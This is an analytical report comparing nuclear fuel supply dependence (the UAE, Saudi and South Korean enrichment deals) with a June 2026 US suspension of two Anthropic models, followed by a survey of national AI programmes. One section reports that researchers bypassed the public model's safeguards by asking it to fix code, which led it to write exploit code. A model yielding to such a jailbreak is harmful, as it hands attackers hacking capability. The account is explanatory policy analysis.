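When Russia invaded Ukraine, its state company Rosatom held about 44 per cent of the world's enrichment capacity, according to the World Nuclear Association. It was also the main source of finished fuel for eighteen Soviet-designed reactors in five EU countries. Other enrichers could supply the uranium at a price. Fuel assemblies, the bundles of rods made to fit one reactor design, were harder to replace because regulators license a new maker's assemblies only after operators have tested them in a working reactor.

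Ukraine had begun that work in 2000, when it started a programme with Westinghouse. It loaded the first test assemblies in 2005. In 2012 it found damage to some of them and stopped loading more until Westinghouse had changed the design. After the invasion Ukraine stopped buying Russian fuel, and in September 2023 it loaded Westinghouse fuel into the last of its reactor types that needed a substitute, 23 years after the programme began.

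Ukraine's early work helped other countries switch from Russian fuel faster. Bulgaria signed with Westinghouse in December 2022 and loaded its first assemblies in 2024. Finland, which had once used British-made fuel in its Soviet-designed reactors, also took about two years. Hungary and Slovakia moved more slowly and still relied mainly on Russian fuel in 2025. EU purchases of Russian assemblies rose sharply in 2023 because utilities were building stocks, and no EU reactor shut down for lack of fuel.

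Supplier diversity therefore protected these countries, but only where someone had already paid to qualify a second supplier. It did less to protect them from higher prices, because the loss of Russian capacity affected every buyer in the world. The United States itself had come to depend on Russia for about a quarter of its enrichment, and when Congress banned Russian uranium in 2024, it allowed waivers until 2028. A US official told reporters in Seoul in October 2026 that Washington had since put about $3 billion into enrichment, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. sees scope for nuclear fuel-cycle cooperation with Korea*.

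### The Emirates' renunciation

American companies can export reactors or reactor fuel only to countries that have a nuclear co-operation agreement with the United States, known as a 123 agreement after the section of American law that governs it. In its agreement, which came into force in December 2009, the United Arab Emirates agreed not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel on its territory. It had already announced this policy in 2008, and had no enrichment programme to close.

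The Emirates wanted reactors quickly and did not want their program mistaken for Iran's. Within days of the agreement taking effect, they ordered four reactors from South Korea, the last of which began commercial operation in 2024. In 2012 they signed fuel contracts with six companies, including suppliers in Russia, France and Britain, worth about $3 billion over fifteen years. They also gave $10 million to the IAEA's fuel bank. The Emirates are the clearest case of a state accepting access to foreign fuel instead of enriching its own, and the arrangement has worked as intended.

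American officials came to call the Emirati terms the gold standard, but few countries have followed. Of the 26 American agreements in force, only those with the Emirates and Taiwan meet it (Menton, 2026, *Is the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal Moving From the Gold Standard*). The Emirati promise is also conditional, because the Emirates can ask to revise their terms if the United States gives a neighbour better ones. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee said the Emirati ambassador told him, after the 2015 agreement allowed Iran to enrich, that the Emirates no longer felt bound. They did not start to enrich, which suggests that the complaint was more about equal treatment than uranium. The Saudi agreement gives them stronger grounds to raise it again, because this time the United States made the concession itself, in a 123 agreement with a neighbour.

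### Saudi Arabia's open option

Saudi Arabia negotiated with the United States for more than a decade and would not accept the Emirati terms. Its energy minister said in 2023 that the kingdom planned to develop the entire fuel cycle, for its own use and for export. Yet it has no power reactor, and Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) cites an international assessment that the uranium deposits the kingdom has explored would be "severely uneconomic" to mine.

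The agreement that the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026 leaves open whether Saudi Arabia will enrich uranium. The two governments will spend two years on a joint study of enrichment. If both then consent in writing, Saudi Arabia could enrich to 5 per cent, and after a further study to 20 per cent. The text does not oblige the United States to supply the technology. Press reports describe a plant that Americans would build and run as a black box. The Arms Control Association cites a Wall Street Journal report that Saudi Arabia could pursue enrichment without the United States after ten years if the study comes out against enrichment. Two side letters that may settle these points are secret.

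The Trump administration also dropped its predecessors' demand for the Additional Protocol. IAEA inspectors would instead get extra access, at 24 hours' notice, to sites where the two countries co-operate. They would apparently have no new right to visit undeclared sites, although undeclared plants were the problem in Iran. Washington could argue that the arrangement is one of the "appropriate safeguards agreements" that the 2011 guidelines accept as a stopgap until the protocol is in force, but Saudi Arabia has refused to adopt the protocol.

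The administration's main argument is that Russia or China would otherwise take the business on looser terms. Both might well sell reactors, but Menton notes that neither has shown much interest in giving its customers enrichment, and Rosatom profits from selling fuel for the life of its reactors. The American energy secretary, Chris Wright, has himself said there is no reason to bring enrichment to Saudi Arabia in the near term. The concession is easier to understand as a trade in which American reactor builders get a long contract and the kingdom gets a right it has no present use for.

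Opponents fear that the Saudis want the option to enrich uranium for military reasons. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said in 2018 that if Iran built a bomb, his country would follow as soon as possible. The Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) reports that an American intelligence assessment of September 2026 concluded that Riyadh had not ruled out nuclear weapons. This evidence does not prove that Riyadh plans to build a weapon, but it makes the economic case for an enrichment plant hard to accept at face value.

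The deal was due to take effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses of Congress voted against it. In early December the Senate was preparing to vote on a resolution to block it, and aides in both parties expected a close result, as ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026) reported. Trump could veto the resolution. He has said that the deal depends on Saudi Arabia recognising Israel, a condition that is not in its text. The Democrats won both houses in November. The analyst Nour Eid, in AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), still expected the deal to come into force in December, but thought the next Congress could make it difficult to carry out.

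### South Korea's request

South Korea builds reactors for export, including the four in the Emirates, but needs American consent to enrich uranium covered by its own 123 agreement. The current version, from 2015, allows enrichment below 20 per cent if a joint commission agrees, but the United States opposed using that provision until November 2025. In a 1992 declaration with North Korea, which the North has long since broken, South Korea also promised not to have enrichment plants.

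South Korea's supply argument is stronger than Saudi Arabia's. President Lee Jae-myung said in December 2025 that South Korea bought about 30 per cent of its enriched uranium from Russia, and that Trump had suggested an equal partnership to produce it. The country's reactors could use the output of a commercial plant. But the partnership could build that plant in the United States, where South Korean companies have already discussed investing in enrichment. This would replace the Russian fuel without changing who controls the technology.

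The reasons for caution about South Korea are also more specific. In 2004 it admitted that its scientists had secretly used lasers in 2000 to enrich a fraction of a gram of uranium, some of it to 77 per cent. The quantity was trivial and the IAEA's board took no action. Unlike Saudi Arabia, South Korea now has the Additional Protocol in force, but in polls most South Koreans regularly support their country having its own nuclear weapons.

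In November 2025 the Trump administration said it would support a process leading to civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea. The two governments opened formal talks in Seoul on 2 June 2026. The Saudi signing seven weeks later gave the Koreans a new grievance. The Korea Times' *US must end double standard on Korea's nuclear fuel rights* (2026) argued that Washington should not deny an ally with a large nuclear industry what it was willing to consider for Saudi Arabia, which has no reactors. The American offer to Saudi Arabia is also conditional, and the United States does not plan to transfer technology to South Korea, so the two cases are more alike than the editorial implied.

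Progress since then has been slow. On 29 October an American official in Seoul saw opportunities for co-operation on enrichment but said many issues remained. A day later a South Korean presidential official said the follow-up security talks were on hold with no second round scheduled, according to The Korea Times' *Time to turn ROK-US agreement into action* (2026). Those talks also cover fuel for the nuclear submarines that South Korea wants to build, which makes it harder to present enrichment as a purely commercial request. Submarine fuel can stay outside normal inspection for years under the kind of arrangement that Brazil is also negotiating.

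## The American suspension of foreign access to two AI models in June 2026

Governments built fuel banks because suppliers had already withheld nuclear fuel for political reasons. AI had no comparable case until June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreigners from using its two newest models. The research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. The public model was available again within three weeks, but by then politicians in several allied countries had concluded that they could not rely on American AI.

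### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards that blocked dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that defend computer systems, through the Project Glasswing programme. Less than three months earlier, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public release, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

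The US government then learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said that officials asked the company to fix the fault or withdraw the model, and that it refused. At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter required the company, until further notice, to have a licence to provide either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person. Export law defines a foreign person as anyone without American citizenship or permanent residence, so the order also covered many foreigners living in the United States and some of Anthropic's staff.

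Anthropic had about ninety minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models kept running.

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, which lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that the list included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The letter did not cover Fable 5. Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July with an extra filter that blocked Amazon's technique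 in over 99 per cent of cases but also rejected more harmless requests. Anthropic promised the US government early access to its future models, staff to help test them, and some of its computing power.

Before the order, Anthropic had let organisations in more than 15 countries use Mythos to look for weaknesses in their own systems, according to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models*. On 30 June, only approved American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5, and Anthropic was still talking to the government about its other partners in the US and abroad.

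### Export law and a running service

Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that runs export controls, confidentially tell a single company that it needs a licence. These letters take effect at once, without a published rule or public comment. The bureau had earlier used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department put interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

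Neither power had clearly applied to people using a model over the internet. Export law mostly concerns goods, software and technical information that leave the country. It also treats revealing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". But a Fable 5 customer receives only the model's answers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that using software on a remote server, without receiving the underlying technology, was not an export. A short-lived rule of January 2025 had covered model weights but not the use of a model. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

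The department could have justified a narrower order more easily. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers the models' weights the clearest fit for export law, because they are the technology itself. But the weights never leave Anthropic's servers, so controlling them would have affected only the company's foreign employees. The paper also says that some of the models' answers might count as controlled technology, for example if they contained information needed for a cyberattack. The letter instead restricted all foreign use, including translations and school essays.

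The department's best defence of that breadth would probably have been that anyone with access to a model can extract part of the technology through distillation, in which a developer puts huge numbers of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers this argument by comparing models to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, yet the deemed-export rule excludes that version. If the possibility of reconstruction does not make sharing ordinary software a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make giving access to a model one. The regulation on military intelligence was also an odd basis for the order, since it concerns a short list of countries and the order also applied to Canadians and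 Japanese.

The order worked despite these doubts. On 18 June members of Congress asked the department for its legal and factual basis, including whether it had followed the consultation process that the 2018 act requires (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told Congress that "is-informed" letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that AI companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they avoid the voluntary pre-release review that President Trump set up on 2 June.

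The nearest precedent is from the 1990s, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) write in *Sovereign by necessity?* that those controls failed because researchers published the methods and programmers shared the software, and the government had largely dismantled the controls by 2000. Nobody outside Anthropic had a copy of Fable 5 to share, so even a legally doubtful letter could end access to it worldwide in an evening.

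### The evidence about Fable 5's safeguards

The government said it was worried that hostile users could "jailbreak" Fable 5, or bypass its safeguards, and use its hacking capabilities. Sacks described the jailbreak as enabling a cyber weapon to operate. The letter itself contained no details of the danger.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and had revealed only a few minor, previously known vulnerabilities. Anthropic later reported that Amazon's researchers had also got the model to write code exploiting one of them. The company then gave the same task to eight other models, including weaker ones of its own and a Chinese one, and all eight could do it.

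Anthropic ran those tests itself and had a commercial reason to play down the problem. But the government published no contrary evidence, and Christakis's *The Anthropic episode* cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved came to regard the document behind the alarm as misleading. On the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this technique. Officials may still have acted reasonably on 12 June, when they had little time to check a warning from a company that knew the model well.

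Anthropic also objected to the standard of recalling a model over a narrow jailbreak. No developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, so in its view this standard would halt new releases across the industry. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said this should happen through a process set out in law that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

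### Reactions in allied countries

Two days after the order, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the loss of the models was an example of what could happen with "overreliance on certain models", and that having only one option is never a good idea. He was recommending more suppliers, which Canada could seek without building its own model.

French politicians who otherwise agreed on little went further. Jordan Bardella, president of the far-right National Rally, wanted faster support for the French developer Mistral. The conservative Bruno Retailleau, a candidate in the 2027 presidential election, warned that a country dependent on others for its technology "can be unplugged overnight". Édouard Philippe, a centre-right former prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said others can unplug any infrastructure whose models and computing power France does not control. On the left,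 Jean-Luc Mélenchon spoke of a digital colony of the United States. Rennolds's *'Wake-up call'* also quotes a serving minister, Benjamin Haddad, who said Europe could not settle for being an open market for technologies that others control. Several of these politicians were preparing to run for president, and each could cite the order as evidence for a policy they already favoured.

Thomas Regnier, a spokesman for the European Commission, said the episode further illustrated the need for technological sovereignty, but also that such measures should not discriminate against partners. The Commission had published its sovereignty programme on 3 June, nine days before the order. In Britain, which has no frontier developer of its own, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called AI capability the central question for national defence (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks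 a global scramble*).

India had joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, in February, but its users lost access to the models along with everyone else. Two days after the order, Kohli (2026) published *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*. Vembu of Zoho, by contrast, did not want public money spent on training the largest models.

The French AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, gave the most detailed response in *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It treated the suspension as the arrival of the "kill switch" that Europeans had long feared, and cited smaller precedents. Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, and a French judge at the International Criminal Court has lost access to American digital services since the United States imposed sanctions on him in 2025. The council's most useful point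 was that hosting an American service in French data centres might give the French government something to bargain with, but the provider could still switch the service off. The council therefore wanted Europe to reserve some of its public computing power for research on frontier models, and to prefer European suppliers in public purchasing.

### The "trusted partners" talks

The leaders of the Group of Seven (G7) wealthy democracies met at Evian in France from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still offline. At the opening dinner, several delegations discussed wider access with Lutnick. The idea was to let "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models despite the restrictions, mainly to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks.

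At a lunch with the leaders on 17 June, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to set rules for AI. Canada supported the idea, but the lunch produced nothing binding (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*). Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said at the lunch that European use of the best models was also in America's interest, because the two financial systems are connected. The leaders' joint statement asked officials to study AI's effects on financial stability, productivity and jobs. The access scheme was still under discussion when the summit ended (The Straits Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). In August Woodward and Rogoyski were still urging dependent states to negotiate guarantees of access, which suggests that the talks had not yet secured any.

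At Evian, allied governments had hoped that "trusted partner" would be a status held by countries. The phrase did enter American practice, but it was applied to individual organisations. The exemption of 26 June went only to particular American organisations, and on the same day another AI developer released its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Washington therefore decides each case, and a government that wants its hospitals or banks included would have to ask again for every new model.

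### A safety recall or a power over allies

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, rejected the idea that the United States had aimed a kill switch at Europe. According to the press accounts he relied on, officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for everyone, including Americans, and turned to export law only after the company refused. He found no other tool that was ready to use. Emergency sanctions require a threat from abroad and exempt informational material, the Defense Production Act is designed to direct production, and no American agency can recall an AI model as it might a medicine. Export law can restrict only foreigners, which would explain why the order applied only to them. He added that Europe itself had championed government action against models with unsafe capabilities.

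His account of the motive fits the evidence better than the French council's. The council described the order as a deliberate move against non-American users and did not mention that American customers lost access to the models too. The quick reversal also supports his account, because a government that wanted to deny AI to its allies would be unlikely to have restored the public version to them within three weeks.

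Motive matters less to a state deciding whether to depend on a supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the order showed a government can withdraw a commercial model at any time, without notice and usually without giving customers any contractual claim. The United States published no criteria and at first made no exception for allies. Christakis himself accepts that the dependence is real. Similarly, when Washington made fuel contracts conditional in 1974, Brazilian officials took this as a reason for Brazil to enrich its own uranium, although the decision had not singled out Brazil.

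*The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) compares the embargo to Edward Snowden's revelations about the extent of American surveillance in 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that one of the programmes did not apply to US citizens, and people elsewhere concluded that it applied to them. Kerry thought that even a short embargo would have the same effect abroad, because it branded allies as adversaries.

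The review that ended the order took place between Washington and Anthropic. American users also lost the models, but members of Congress could question the responsible official, and Legion LegalTech could sue in a federal court in Washington. Allied governments had no comparable way to challenge the decision, and their main recourse was to raise it with Lutnick over dinner. By Pettit's standard of non-domination, the episode strongly supports the complaint about subjection, and Christakis's defence of American motives does not answer that complaint.

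The suspension also supports the complaint about cut-offs, though less than the headlines suggested. The order removed the two best models for 18 days and left older ones running, so most customers had something to fall back on. But such a cut-off leaves customers no time to prepare, and they cannot stockpile a model that runs on someone else's servers.

The episode offers little evidence on the complaint about learning, because Fable 5's customers were not learning to build such a model before 12 June and were no closer to building one after 1 July. Anthropic's foreign employees were the exception, since they were acquiring the skills that dependent states lack, and for two weeks the order barred them from the models they worked on. The French council saw a chance to recruit such people, but admitted that France had very few places where they could do the same work, apart from a few firms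 such as Mistral and AMI Labs.

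## National AI programmes, layer by layer

The customers who lost access to Fable 5 in June 2026 controlled no part of the system they were using. A government that wants to avoid that position must choose which parts to control: the chips and data centres, the weights, the data, the skilled staff, or the service that delivers the answers. Few governments try to control all of them. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that the debate is stuck on a choice between fully sovereign and fully open systems, although every country mixes domestic and foreign parts.

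The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, counts government-backed AI projects in its Sovereign AI Index. CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI* lists 185 up to June 2026. Infrastructure such as data centres makes up 59 per cent of them, models 32 per cent and data 9 per cent. In 2023 only 16 governments had a project. By mid-2026, according to CNAS's *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), 67 countries had at least one, though 40 per cent of them had only one.

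The United Arab Emirates and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment, and outside the ten largest spenders a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars. These sums include announced plans as well as money already spent, so they overstate what governments have built. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have a disclosed foreign partner, usually an American company. The share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 per cent after April 2026, but governments do not always name their suppliers.

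### What a state can control

A state has a little control over compute if a foreign company's data centre stands on its territory, more if its own companies own the chips, and most if they can also make them. The United States and China have 90 per cent of the computing power needed for frontier AI, by CNAS's figures, and the American company Nvidia supplies the chips for 45 per cent of the infrastructure projects in the index. A state can afford a small system, but not to compete with the largest developers. France paid €25 million for a computer with 112 AI chips from AMD, another American company, or about €223,000 per chip including the rest of the system. Google's parent company, Alphabet, alone expected to invest about $200 billion in 2026. Export controls can also delay purchases, as American controls on Nvidia chips did with Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

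A state that already has the chips can keep using them for years. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 220 interruptions in 54 days that it traced to faulty chips or their memory. If each had meant a dead chip, Meta would have lost about 9 per cent of its chips in a year. At that rate, a state that could not buy spares would still have more than 60 per cent of its chips after five years. But it would get no more security updates from Nvidia, and its rivals would be buying faster chips.

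Controlling a model's weights means having a copy and the legal right to run and alter it. Copying an open-weight model costs almost nothing, and most governments with a model project start from one. Of the 25 projects in the index that disclose their starting point, 14 use Meta's Llama. Another 21 projects had trained smaller models from scratch by June 2026, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024.

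Training one of these models costs less than spending at the frontier suggests. The South Korean company SK Telecom trained A.X K1, a model with 519 billion parameters (another name for weights), on 1,024 to 1,536 Nvidia chips for about 73 days. That is at most 2.7 million chip-hours, or about $8 million if a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, not counting staff, data or failed attempts. About two-thirds of models trained from scratch are much smaller, with fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

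Singh and Sengupta distinguish data localisation from data sovereignty. A localisation law keeps data on servers inside the country but may let foreigners manage it. Sovereignty also requires control over the technology that stores and processes the data. Few governments spend much on data, although public records and text in small languages are among the few things they have that foreign developers lack. Iceland gave OpenAI high-quality Icelandic-language data in return for access to the company's models. Much of the other training text comes from the public web, which no state controls.

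Skilled staff are the hardest part to own because they can leave, and the CNAS index has no category for them. Few people have trained a very large model, and most of them work for the American and Chinese companies that make the leading ones. Suppliers offer training. Nvidia, for example, teaches local developers to use its sovereign AI products, but much of what they learn applies only to Nvidia's systems.

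The last layer is deployment, meaning who runs the service and under whose law. According to Chatham House, Microsoft, Google and Amazon account for close to two-thirds of the American cloud market, and they also sell most of the "sovereign" clouds abroad. An American law, the CLOUD Act, lets the authorities demand data that American companies hold in other countries. Stanford HAI describes several ways of limiting that exposure:

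- The American company runs the cloud but adds controls, such as letting the customer keep the encryption keys.
- A local company runs the cloud with the American company's technology.
- The customer runs a copy of the system that has no connection to the provider's network, and sometimes none to the internet. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are the main users.

All of these cost more than an ordinary cloud. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend their European services, in effect admitting that such an order could apply to them.

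Singh and Sengupta propose a formula for how the layers depend on one another. They score a state's control of its data (D), compute (C) and models (M) from 0 to 1, and set M = 1 − e^(−ax) + θDC, with a maximum of 1. Here x is spending on models, a is how well the state turns that spending into results, and θ is how strongly data and compute reinforce each other. Because the formula multiplies D by C, more control of compute adds little to a state's control of its models if it has little control of its data. They conclude that a state weak in either data or compute will struggle to control its models, but in their formula enough spending on models alone also brings M close to 1. They chose the formula's form for convenience and did not test it against real programmes.

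### India's AI Mission

India approved its AI Mission in March 2024 with a five-year budget of 10,372 crore rupees (about $1.2 billion; a crore is ten million). According to Financial Express' *Inside India’s Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance*, 44 per cent is for computing, 19 per cent for models and 2 per cent for datasets. The ministry spent only 19 crore in the first year and cut the second year's budget from 2,000 crore to 800. The third year's budget is 1,000 crore. If the ministry spends all of that, it will have used less than 18 per cent of the five-year total after three years.

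The mission subsidises access to chips that 15 private companies rent out, and does not own most of them itself. By June 2026 the companies offered more than 45,000 chips. ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reported that officials had approved 9.3 million chip-hours for 237 projects by August, enough to keep 45,000 chips busy for less than nine days. The research firm Rhodium Group found in October that nearly 80 per cent of the chips were idle. It explained that few Indian start-ups train models and that India's large IT companies prefer global clouds. India therefore seems to lack teams that train models more than it lacks chips, and the budget for chips does not address the lack of teams.

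The mission supports 20 model proposals. ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) lists a speech model from Gnani.AI, a family of multilingual models from BharatGen, and models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters from Sarvam AI. Sarvam trained the larger one from scratch and published its weights in February 2026. The state may take a 1 to 2 per cent stake in Sarvam in return for subsidised computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. Late in 2026 the ministry announced EKA-1, a 26-billion-parameter model for mathematics and coding from Socket AI, and two smaller models from ZenteiQ.

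None of these is close to the frontier. Sarvam's Pratyush Kumar called the November version of its large model one of the best in the "Flash-Lite class", Google's name for its lightest and cheapest models, in Business Today's *Sarvam AI targets global inference players with Token Factory*. Sarvam's model is designed for Indian languages and runs on a single chip, so it may still be the better choice for a call centre in Tamil Nadu.

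Much of the programme's technology remains foreign. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top official, said in NDTV's *No Misuse Of IndiaAI Support By Sarvam AI* that the mission had never relied on Nvidia alone and also offered AMD chips and Google's TPUs. But AMD and Google are American too, and ZenteiQ trained its models on TPUs in Google's cloud. Krishnan expected little harm from American chip export restrictions because the US government sees India as a trusted partner, although that status had not protected Indian users in June.

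If American suppliers withdrew, most commercial AI in India would stop within hours. Kumar estimates that the country uses a few trillion tokens (pieces of text that a model reads or writes) a day and imports most of them. The government would lose less, because some departments already use open-weight models to keep data in India, and EKA-1 can run on machines with no outside connection. These systems could keep running for as long as the chips lasted, probably several years. India could even keep training models the size of A.X K1, which was trained on at most 1,536 chips, if it could gather enough suitable chips from its 15 suppliers.

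### France, Mistral and the European computing sites

France's national champion, Mistral AI, is a private company founded in Paris in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, more than the Indian government plans to spend on AI in five years. Most of the money came from ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines used to print the most advanced chips. The European Union mainly funds computing. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced AI chips, on which European developers could train very large models. It already supports smaller "AI factories" attached to public supercomputers, such as a $97 million health project in Galicia, in north-western Spain.

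The chips are almost all American. Mistral trained Mistral Large 3, a 675-billion-parameter open-weight model released in December 2025, on 3,000 Nvidia chips. Germany's JUPITER, Europe's most powerful public supercomputer, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips. The French company SiPearl designs processors for European supercomputers, but no European company sells an AI chip that could equip a gigafactory.

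Mistral's models are far behind the leaders. In August 2026, the main European models scored below 31 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several difficult tests. The weakest of South Korea's four national entries scored 31, and the best American model scored 63. But other governments build on Mistral's weights, which gives it influence that India's developers lack. In the CNAS index, Mistral ties with Google's Gemma as the second most common base for national models.

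French companies have gone furthest in putting American clouds under local management. S3NS, majority-owned by the defence company Thales, runs Google's cloud technology, and Bleu, a joint venture of the telecoms company Orange and the IT firm Capgemini, runs Microsoft's. Both sought SecNumCloud, France's strictest security certificate, which requires data to stay under European law. Amazon staffs its separate European cloud only with EU residents, but Amazon still owns it, so Stanford HAI considers its legal protection narrower.

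Without American suppliers, Mistral could go on serving its existing models from chips in Europe, and anyone with a copy of its weights could do the same. S3NS and Bleu would keep their machines and French staff, but they depend on software from Google and Microsoft. No operator has had to run such a cloud without their updates, so nobody knows how long it would stay secure. The gigafactories would suffer most, since five of them would need half a million chips that Europe cannot make. Europe could retaliate to some extent by withholding ASML's machines, which American chip designers depend on, but that would also cut its own supply of new chips.

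### South Korea's national model competition

South Korea launched its competition in June 2025, aiming for at least 95 per cent of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). The government selected five teams and has been eliminating them in rounds. It gave each team the use of 768 advanced Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026 and promised about 1,000 for the second half.

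In August South Korea's national AI programme kept LG AI Research, SK Telecom and Upstage and dropped the start-up Motif Technologies, despite Motif's strong results on global tests (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points, and expert and user evaluations for the other 60. The remaining teams did better on criteria other than benchmarks, such as commercial use. The judges therefore eliminated the team closest to the official target, since Motif's model was the best in the world from outside the United States and China.

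South Korea is still far from its 95 per cent target, but it has been catching up. In January its best model scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, 63 per cent of the world's best score of 51, according to 이, in *독자 AI모델 업스테이지·SKT·LG 3곳 다음 단계 진출…모티프는 고배*. By August it scored 47, 75 per cent of the leader's 63. LG released an improved model, K-EXAONE 2.5, in November. In the company's own tests, it slightly beat a light model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on three of four measures but lost to another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, on three of four. 이 treated these tests with caution in *LG AI 'K-엑사원 2.0', 中 딥시크 따라잡았다...한국형 소버린 AI도 성장중*.

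The government has concluded that 1,000 chips per team are too few. It has budgeted about 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) for a separate frontier programme that would fund fewer recipients. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told parliament that the new programme would supply more than 10,000 chips, according to 서 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정*. An opposition member said private investment was expected to add another 11 trillion won and asked whether companies would feel pressured to contribute.

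The aim has also become more modest. Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister in charge, called matching the American companies unrealistic in an interview with 안 (2026), in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*. He thought the money could bring South Korea close to the best Chinese open models, and that this would be enough for a great many purposes. When he announced the August results, he had cited Mythos 5 and export controls as reasons for having a Korean model, according to OhmyNews' *독자 AI 모델 '3강' 굳혔다... 업스테이지·SKT·LG AI연구원 다음 단계로*.

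The government is also creating demand, which India's programme lacks. The Korea Times' *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026) reports that SK Telecom, KT and Kakao will each open a public AI service under the name "AI for all". Báo Mới's *Dự án 'AI toàn dân'* reports that the services will be free and that the developers must use Korean models for at least half of what they offer, but may use foreign models for the rest.

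South Korea would probably lose the least of the four if American suppliers withdrew. The Korean half of the public services could keep running on chips already in the country, and the teams could train improved models on those chips for some years. Domestic chips could gradually take over some of the work of running models. Upstage is working with the Korean chip designer FuriosaAI, and Rebellions, another Korean chip designer, belongs to SK Telecom's consortium. SK Hynix and Samsung, both Korean, make most of the memory that Nvidia's AI chips need, so a long American embargo would hurt both sides. But the frontier programme would stall unless its 10,000 chips had already arrived.

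### Switzerland's Apertus

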